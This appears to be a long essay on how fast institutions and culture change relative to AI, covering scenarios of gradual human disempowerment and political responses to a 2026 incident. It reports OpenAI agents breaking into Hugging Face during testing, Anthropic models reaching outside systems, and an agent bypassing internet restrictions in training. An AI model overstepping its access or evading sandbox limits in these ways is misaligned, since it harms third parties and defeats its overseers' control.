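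*AI 2027* handles rates better than any of the optimistic essays because it gives a month for nearly every step. The dates also show how far behind even a fast government falls. If each progress multiplier stays constant until the next one is given, OpenBrain makes about 110 months, or nine years, of algorithmic progress in the eight months from the start of February to the end of September 2027. In the same eight months, the government gets from its briefing on Agent-2 to just before the Oversight Committee is set up.

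Technology and politics affect each other throughout AI 2027. More capable AI frightens officials, who then help OpenBrain race, and in one ending public pressure helps to slow the technology down. The scenario is weakest on employment. English farm workers rioted when machines took their winter income, and if jobs disappear faster than AI 2027 predicts, voters could go much further than expressing their views in polls.

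AI 2027 includes many details that could prove wrong, such as the size of a protest and the approval rating of a company. The order of events is a better test of its politics than the dates, because it is fair to expect that slower AI would delay the political steps as well. If Congress passed a strict law on advanced AI before any president had put government staff inside an AI company, or if a court blocked the first attempt to put them there, AI 2027 would be wrong about which institutions move first, whatever year it happened.

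## Scenarios in which institutions and culture also change

In *AI 2027*, a few officials act within months while Congress, the courts and most families carry on much as before. Three other works, written between 2016 and 2025, predict that customs, families and governments will change as well, but they differ on why and how fast.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But firms also depend on workers and customers, governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures depend on people to pass on ideas, and this dependence protects people even when nobody is trying to.

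In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working, so they have to make what those people want. If AI replaces workers, households have less to spend, and markets shift toward what AI systems need, such as energy and computers. In the paper's simplified model, wages first rise and then collapse before AI can do every task. People could therefore feel prosperous during the years when they could most easily object.

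A government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, where citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics. Automated police and soldiers would also replace people who can refuse an order. Elections might still take place on time, but the winners would ask AI which laws to propose, how to write them and what the existing law says. A forecast of normal elections would then come true even though who governs had changed.

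Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually has none left to spread it, but this limit disappears if AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change by generating and testing far more variants of ideas than people could. People would then have less time to develop what they call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam that people learned slowly.

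Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can do harm as well as keep them in check. States regulate markets and voters control states, but tobacco companies also used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely on the government for money and it no longer needs their taxes.

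This answer shows only that the checks could fail. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them as officials and soldiers, and no country has yet had a government that needs its people for almost nothing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people organize, form coalitions and fight back, as the English labourers did when they smashed threshing machines. He also points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He uses "social singularity"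 to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. Society would then change before the technology arrived, which reverses Ogburn's usual order.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to weaken it, and that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down. The second argument works only late in the process, once the state has the technology and no longer needs human police. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when people still have jobs and can strike.

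*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no dates. It calls its scenario "gradual" to distinguish it from a sudden seizure of power by AI, and the process could take five years or fifty. Kulveit and colleagues note that economies, states and cultures have sometimes changed radically "in a matter of years". They propose ways to track the process, which could also show whether it has started, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular content that people create.

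### A thousand years of experience in one year

The economist Robin Hanson gives a much more definite rate in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. This model, which he calls an "em" (short for emulation), thinks and feels like the person it came from, but its owners can copy it and run it faster.

Ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, so a four-year presidential term would feel to them like 4,000 years, about the time from the Bronze Age to the present. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that their economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years today. He thinks the era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Two years of monthly doublings would make the economy about 17 million times larger.

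In Hanson's account, competition drives the social change. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so wages fall almost to the cost of running an em's computer. Ems work perhaps 12 subjective hours a day. Many are "spurs", temporary copies that do one task for a few hours and then end or retire. Ems regard ending this way less as dying than as forgetting an afternoon.

Clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, replace families. Ems trust their clan more than people today trust their relatives, and clans take over much of finance, legal liability and politics. Romance survives, but children are rare. Giving each em one vote works badly, presumably because a candidate could make copies of supporters, so Hanson suggests weighting each em's vote by its speed.

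Values change as well. Hanson thinks farming societies needed strict rules about work, hierarchy and religion, and that people relaxed those rules as industry made them rich. He thinks poor, hard-working ems would return to them. This is a better explanation of cultural change than most forecasters offer, because it predicts which way values will move. If competition makes a population poorer, its members should become more religious and more deferential.

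Hanson expects the humans who remain to change very little. They can't earn wages, so they retire and live on their investments, and those who own some quickly become rich. In his scenario, fast and slow cultures exist side by side because habits and values change at the speed of the minds that hold them, and two years is a short time for a human.

The estimate of a year or two is weak, however. Hanson bases it partly on the fact that foraging, farming and industry each grew faster than the era before, and three cases are very few for a trend. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), an otherwise interested review, counts a related assumption, that intelligence is hard to understand, among the book's most uncertain. Hanson expected ems to come first, but AI models now do a great deal of programming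 and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Hanson's point about speed may still apply to AI that isn't a copy of a person. Amodei's powerful AI would think 10 to 100 times faster than people, which would give it 20 to 200 years of experience in two calendar years. But Hanson could predict marriages and religion among ems because they began as people. We have no comparable basis for predicting what customs, if any, a population of AI agents would develop.

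A critique published by Econlib (2016) argues that ems would probably come into conflict with humans. By Hanson's own numbers, one calendar year contains about 33 em generations of 30 years each. If the risk of a war with humans were only 1% per generation, the cumulative risk would be about 28% after one year and 49% after two. The critique adds that ems would vastly outnumber humans and soon develop an identity of their own.

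Hanson replies in the book that humans would be like today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob, and that ems would feel grateful to humans. He also recommends mixing human and em institutions. The comparison with retirees is reassuring for the first few months but less convincing after that, because today's workers know their own parents, while Hanson himself expects a division between ems who remember the human era and ems who don't.

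### Companion bans in 2027, AI cults by 2030

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), a scenario L Rudolf L first published on his blog, describes changes that happen within ordinary people's lifetimes. It gives dates for changes in politics, belief and family life as well as in technology.

| Date in the scenario | Politics | Family, belief and custom |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Australia and Canada ban under-16s from talking to most AIs that have a voice or a human-like avatar | A minority of people give up almost all human contact for AI |
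| 2027 | South Korea bans personalized AI companions; the EU makes their users register | Some governments pay influencers to praise marriage and children |
| 2028 | The EU requires human involvement in many company and government tasks | Protest movements form, including one that wants to return to the technology of 2020 |
| By about 2030 | American politicians argue over legally required jobs and a basic income | Hundreds of thousands of small groups follow AI-made creeds; one has a few million American members |
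| Early 2030s | A full basic income still looks too expensive, with growth at 5% a year | Intellectual achievement loses prestige, while charm and conformity gain it |

Religion changes quickly in this scenario because AI makes charisma easy to produce. For less than $1,000, someone starting a cult can create a wise and attractive AI leader, pose as its assistant, and give followers their own apps, news and encyclopedia. Family life changes because AI companions are patient and agreeable. Governments worried about birth rates respond with bans and advertising, but users get around the bans with open-source models.

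Politics moves more slowly because voters mostly react to losses after they happen, and companies avoid the mass layoffs that would speed up that reaction. Managers like large teams, and mass layoffs attract online mobs and lose know-how, so firms keep their staff and stop hiring. By 2030, many office workers spend a few hours a day on meetings and approvals while AI does the work.

In L Rudolf L's scenario, the slowness of organizations changes the culture. Their caution lets older employees keep their salaries, but young people can't find a first job. The younger generation's values change as a result, and ambition goes out of fashion because it is no longer rewarded. This differs from the split between fast technology and slow politics and culture, in which slow organizations are a source of stability.

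The scenario also includes a version of the mechanism that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. By 2027, some politicians privately realize that a country with an AI-powered economy could do without much of its population, although their governments still publicly urge people to have children.

Readers on the forum LessWrong mostly objected to the scenario's pace. One reader thought AI progress "seems to mysteriously decelerate around 2030" and expected the world to look much stranger after that. L Rudolf L replied that AI keeps getting smarter but people stop noticing, because experiments, factories and human decisions have become the bottlenecks. The reader still expected robot factories to multiply much faster than the scenario allows, perhaps as quickly as grass within a year or two. If he is right, the early 2030s would bring far more upheaval than the unemployed graduates and AI cults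 in the scenario.

Another reader argued that AI companies would replace the American government because it would react too slowly. L Rudolf L answered that politicians are good at spotting threats to their own power, and that one government would face several competing companies. That is a good reason to expect the government to survive, but politicians who protect their own power don't necessarily protect that of citizens.

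Some of the cultural predictions are little more than guesses. One reader thought the murderous AI "revenge cults" started by people who lost their jobs were too extreme. The author says the scenario is deliberately specific, which makes it easy to check. For example, governments and pollsters can count the laws on AI companions and the people who use them.

### How many people have AI companions?

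Surveys already give figures for AI companionship, but the figures vary enormously because the surveys measure different things. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults what they use chatbots for, and its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers teenagers. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media asked teenagers specifically about AI companions. Shimabukuro (2026) compares Pew's results with those of an Elon University survey.

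| Survey | People asked | What they do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Use chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| Pew, February 2026 | The same | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Elon University, 2026 | 1,000 people | Use AI for companionship, broadly defined | 27% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Have used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
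| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Have used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | The same | Use one for social interaction and relationships | 33% |

Elon's figure is much higher than Pew's partly because Elon's definition includes using AI for amusement. As Shimabukuro points out, someone who asks ChatGPT for a limerick about a cat isn't looking for a companion. Common Sense Media's 33% includes role-playing and conversation practice as well as friendship and romance. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) gives Pew's narrower figure for teenagers, which is close to the one for adults.

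Most teenagers who have tried an AI companion don't seem to be replacing their friends with it. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80% of users spend more time with real friends than with AI companions, 67% find talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people, and 46% of teenagers see companions mainly as tools. These figures are self-reported, and heavy users may understate their time with chatbots. Even so, they don't suggest the mass withdrawal from human contact that would change family life within a few years.

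Young adults' use of chatbots for emotional support may be the start of a wider change. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that they use chatbots this way at about twice the rate of all adults. If they keep the habit as they age, it will spread as one generation replaces another, which takes decades. If they are just quicker to try new products, older people may catch up much sooner. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

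Chatbots have spread quickly. *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day* describes a Pew survey taken about three years after ChatGPT's release. But television also spread quickly, from about 9% of American homes in 1950 to almost 90% in 1960. The internet still takes up far more of teenagers' attention than chatbots do. About 40% of teens said they were online almost constantly, up from 24% a decade earlier, while 4% said they used chatbots that often.

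These figures show rapid early adoption, but none of them measures a change in how people form friendships, marry or raise children, so they don't show that AI is changing culture faster than television or the internet did. To make that comparison, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and check whether those who took up AI companions drifted away from friends and partners more than similar people who didn't. They would also need comparable results for the early years of television or social media.

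### Is AI changing how people talk?

Language offers more direct evidence of cultural change, because researchers have recordings from before and after ChatGPT appeared. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", have become much more common in writing, but this is weak evidence because some of that writing came straight from a chatbot. Someone who uses the same words in an unplanned conversation has probably picked them up as a habit.

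*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looks for this habit in podcasts. The researchers first had GPT models edit human-written texts and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions than in the originals. "Delve" scored highest for the early models. They then collected 1,407,131 podcast episodes on subjects including science, business and sport, and used a computer model to pick out spontaneous conversations, since a host could be reading a script written by ChatGPT. They report a measurable influence on speech.

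*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also compares how often words that AI overuses and a group of ordinary words appeared in unscripted spoken English before and after 2022. Most of the overused words became more common, but the overall increase was moderate and smaller than the sharp rises in writing.

Many of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. AI models may have learned the trend from people and then strengthened it, which would be a weaker influence than starting it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe how people would have spoken over the same years without AI. A comparison group of similar speakers who rarely encountered AI-written text would help, but such people are getting harder to find.

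A few favourite words are also a very small part of culture. People who say "delve" more often may hold the same beliefs and live in the same kind of household as before. The speech studies show that a new technology can affect a habit within a few years, which counts against the idea that culture only changes between generations. But slang and catchphrases have always spread quickly, including through radio and television. To show that AI spreads words faster than broadcasting did, researchers would have to measure how quickly words from early broadcasts entered everyday conversation, using recordings that are much scarcer than podcasts.

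## How politics responded to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Political changes are easier to date than changes in how people talk or make friends, because letters, hearings and votes have dates. Governments also had a single event to react to in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. If fear of AI can make institutions move faster, the effect should be visible in the months after the attack.

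Ogburn had to infer when his half-century lag began, but the starting date here is public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, counted below as day 0. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on day 5 that the agents were its own. Later events are harder to attribute to the attack, because politicians and companies were already arguing about the speed of AI.

### Letters within days, commitments after ten weeks

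The table sorts events into four kinds: statements, investigations, voluntary commitments and binding laws. A statement commits nobody to anything, and a bill counts as a statement until it passes. Investigations include hearings. Unlike a binding law, a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty if broken.

| Day | Date | Event | Kind | Was it a reaction to the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
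| 7 | 23 July | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act on advanced AI | Statement | Mostly not; they published the proposal in June |
| 12 | 28 July | AI company employees ask for tools to slow AI down | Statement | Partly |
| 15 | 31 July | Dozens of campaign groups ask Congress to investigate | Statement | Yes |
| 49 | 3 September | Two House members propose security standards for AI agents | Statement | Yes |
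| 50 | 4 September | Authors of three state AI laws ask companies to agree on a pace | Statement | Unclear |
| 55 | 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Investigation | Yes |
| 71 | 25 September | The US announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Voluntary commitment | Unclear; it followed a summit |
| 75 | 29 September | Six chief executives sign a White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Partly |
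| 76 | 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Investigation | Yes |
| 76 | 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms a probe of AI companies | Investigation | No; it had already begun |
| 110 | 3 November | Voters pass more than 40 measures restricting data centres | Binding law | Probably very little |
| 126 | 19 November | The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor outlines a stricter version | Statement | Partly |

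Only the data-centre measures are binding, and they cover buildings rather than the behaviour of AI agents. By day 141, Congress hadn't passed a law in response to the attack. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members had no clear consensus on what such a law should contain.

### Responses that had already started

The attack influenced legislation less than the dates alone suggest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission, but they had already set out a framework on 4 June that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

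It is less clear that the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was a response to the attack. Its short statement warns about AI that automates AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. It launched with 1,134 names, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The launch came only a week after OpenAI's admission, so the organizers had probably started earlier. Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to the same article, Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.

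Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, in case the world needed one. They didn't ask any company to slow down, so the letter was more modest than its reputation suggests.

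Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, began its probe before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The probe is the clearest case of an action that could be mistaken for a response to the attack, since Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed it.

Some binding rules also happened to be signed or take effect around the time of the attack. Illinois's governor signed an AI audit law on 6 July, and China's rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect on 15 July, the day before the disclosure. The EU's amendment to its AI Act entered into force on day 11, eight months after the Commission proposed it.

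California's laws from September are harder to classify, so the table leaves them out. Legislators there normally have to introduce bills by February and finish voting by the end of August, and the governor then has until the end of September to decide. A bill that became law that month therefore probably began well before the attack, although legislators can rewrite a bill in its last weeks.

### Why the first investigation took eight weeks

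On day 15, campaigners asked for an investigation. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* doubted that the Republican majorities in Congress would act on a request from mostly liberal groups. But 40 days later, Hawley, a Republican, became the first senator to open an investigation.

Congress's calendar explains part of the delay. Members spend most of August away from Washington, so at the end of July Trahan wanted hearings "when Congress returns".

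Senators also needed facts. On 26 August, METR published an assessment by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who had spent six days at OpenAI. Hawley cited it in the six-page letter he sent on 9 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. (AP dates his investigation to 10 September.) He accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the test continue. The assessment couldn't settle whether this was true, because the researchers focused on a single week and didn't examine when OpenAI found out.

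Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over documents, but his subcommittee held its hearing the day before the deadline. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said Altman, the company's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear. Senators questioned other witnesses instead, presumably without all of OpenAI's documents.

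In 2018, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress 24 days after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Congress wasn't on its August break then, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, it gives no reason to think Congress investigates technology companies faster now than it used to.

Liu reports that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's existing law on unauthorized computer access instead of waiting for Congress. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The lawsuit fits Dickinson's argument that general laws already cover AI, but filing it took 75 days and a ruling will take longer.

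### Officials who already had the power

The American government's most forceful action came before the attack. Nolan writes that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. Officials acted quickly and didn't need a new law, but Nolan says they had few rules and little transparency.

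The Commerce Department moved quickly again in the autumn, this time over chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal that began on 29 October, when the *New York Times* reported that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was a suspected Chinese agent with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. The department tightened its rules on renting chips abroad 18 days after the report, and added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist a week later. It had a head start, because it had investigated Megaspeed for months the year before. But the episode shows that a frightened or embarrassed government can impose binding rules within weeks if an agency already has the authority.

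Nobody had comparable authority over how an AI company tests its agents. In June, President Trump had issued an executive order asking AI developers for voluntary commitments, including government review of new models before release. The September accord, signed by Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, continued this approach. AP says it relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The president describes his policy as "self-policing", though the accord leaves room for later regulation.

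The channel with China is also voluntary. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the announcement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Governments plan summits well in advance, so the date of the announcement doesn't show how quickly the two sides would respond to an incident. It matters more whether either government uses the channel during the next incident.

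Other governments didn't legislate either. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September, day 53, listed no bill on the most advanced AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. Its concern was human rights, so it might well have recommended the same without the attack. The European Commission had a law it could use, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

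### Companies stopped work sooner

AI companies paused some of their own work before any government required it. By 30 July, two weeks after the disclosure, Axios had reported Altman saying that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI told Nolan that it had also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

On day 33, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until day 43. Anthropic had found that its own models had gained access to outside systems three times. On day 46, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

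These pauses, like export controls, were quick because a few people could decide on them without a vote. But the companies could also end them whenever they liked. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. Within five days OpenAI had paused again, this time more broadly, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

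Competition also limits how long a company will stop on its own. The employees wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted governments involved. Amodei's call for a slowdown that September was based on the same problem.

### Did AI decide the midterm elections?

Americans voted on day 110. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

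The first question combines two subjects, and data centres were probably the larger one. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them shaped key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that the Democrats Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many of them. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having heard of Hugging Face.

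On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August people had noticed the attack but were much more worried about data centres. She thinks the two concerns then merged, as safety fears joined a wider anger at AI companies. That would explain how an incident with few direct victims became part of an election campaign, but it also makes the attack's own effect on the vote almost impossible to isolate.

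Evidence from election spending is mixed. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two networks of campaign groups. Public First, which Amodei helps fund and which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those 48 were in safe seats, so the higher win rate is not clear evidence of a victory for light regulation.

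White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races instead. Of the twelve with a result by the next morning, the industries' groups had backed the losing side in nine. But she counted cryptocurrency and AI money together, so some of those defeats may have had little to do with AI.

The Democrats would probably have done well anyway. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and FedScoop noted in early August that polls already favoured Democrats to win the House, before the attack was widely known. The stronger claim is that candidates came to expect AI to win them votes. Fixed election dates can speed politics up as well as slow it down, since voters got their say less than four months after the attack because an election was already due.

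### Thirty-one House Republicans

The same election date held up legislation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September, Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified the president's opposition as another obstacle, and the election didn't remove it.

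Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everybody votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

That isn't hopeless, because several Republicans have already sponsored AI bills. Mike Lawler co-sponsored the September bill on AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*), and Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored one requiring a "kill switch" in AI models. Moran also helps lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

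Politicians agree more easily on electricity. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres, though this wasn't the final vote. Congress has also tried to speed up chip controls by attaching them to the defence bill, which it passes every year. AI safety rules could be attached to it too, if their supporters first agreed on a text.

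The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal without getting closer to becoming law. The July version would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI helps build its successors. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes by 1 December, so the stricter text may have lost the bill the Republican support it needs.

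States may act before the federal government does. In November, Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three existing state laws had already told AI companies to agree on a common framework for pacing AI.

### Which parts of politics sped up?

Political attention sped up most. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, and that Congress did little in response. Two years later, senators were discussing a ban on superintelligence, and candidates were campaigning on AI. The executive branch acted quickly where it had the power to act and wanted to use it. Investigation was no faster than in 2018, and federal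 lawmaking remained slow.

Congress hasn't passed a law, but it is too early to conclude that it can't respond. Even the EU's quick amendment to the AI Act took 250 days. A response that took as long from 16 July 2026 would arrive on 23 March 2027, less than three months into the new Congress. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps growing tenfold a year, it will grow almost fivefold in that time.

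One incident is also too little evidence to separate the attack's effect from the effects of other events that summer, including Anthropic's break-ins, a public resignation by one of its researchers and the fight over data centres. Nor does it show how politicians would react to something much worse. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, and few voters lost anything. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt advanced AI development, expects resistance to regulation to break "dramatically" once it starts to weaken, as resistance to workmen's compensation eventually did.

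## Whether fast technology and slow institutions can coexist

In the nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, AI kept improving and Congress passed no law in response. A large gap in speed can last for months, but the compressed century would need it to last for a decade. In that time, slow institutions may delay the technology, or the technology may disrupt the institutions, and either would narrow the gap.

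### What one slow step costs

Suppose a project consists of steps that follow one another, and AI speeds up only some of them. If s is the share of the original time that goes on steps that don't speed up, and k is the speed-up of the rest, then:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Here is what it implies for a century's progress when AI makes the other steps ten times faster (k = 10), and when it makes them instantaneous:

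| Share that doesn't speed up (s) | Overall speed-up at k = 10 | Time for a century's progress at k = 10 | Time if the other steps take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 years | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 19 years | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 37 years | 30 years |

If AI speeds up the other steps tenfold (k = 10), the century fits into 12 years only if the slow steps originally took no more than about 2% of the time. The share is much larger for a typical new drug, which takes five or six years of laboratory and animal work and 10.5 years of trials and review. Making the laboratory and animal work ten times faster, without shortening trials and review, would reduce the total only from about 16 years to 11.

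The formula assumes that the steps run in sequence, but Amodei's point about parallel work still applies because the waits on different projects can overlap. The slow steps would then delay the century's progress without reducing it.

But waits overlap only if the slow step can handle every case at once. A rule requiring 15 days' notice can apply to a hundred meetings during the same 15 days. If an agency has enough staff to review only 50 drugs a year and receives 500 applications, its backlog grows by 450 a year, and patients get at most 50 new drugs a year however fast the laboratories work. Legislatures and courts also have limited capacity, because the same few people have to consider each question.

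A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argues that new technology would remove the experimental bottleneck, and that human-like robots alone could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. That would lower s in the laboratory but would not shorten a notice period. The commenter adds that if Amodei expects people to slow progress on purpose, he should say so.

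### Weak links in the economy

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where they call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". The rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's rocket were a weak link in this sense. They became brittle in the cold and caused the shuttle to explode in 1986, which better engines wouldn't have prevented. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that organizational and political change can be a weak link too.

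Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share a of GDP, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same measure Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. At σ = ½ the exponent is 1, which gives the bottleneck formula with an infinite k. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter.

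Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other goods is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely is about a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

Those are one-off gains. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If this process continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in the faster version, growth doesn't jump suddenly in the next few years, but an economy growing at 10% a year doubles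 every seven years, which would affect politics.

The estimates behind these simulations are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines in the private business sector improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

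In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, since that is where the profits would be. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment, because slow growth in human labour is the main limit on the model economy's growth. Restrepo (2025) goes further and argues that, as computing power expands, the economy will eventually automate all the work that limits growth, leaving people at most some of the work that doesn't.

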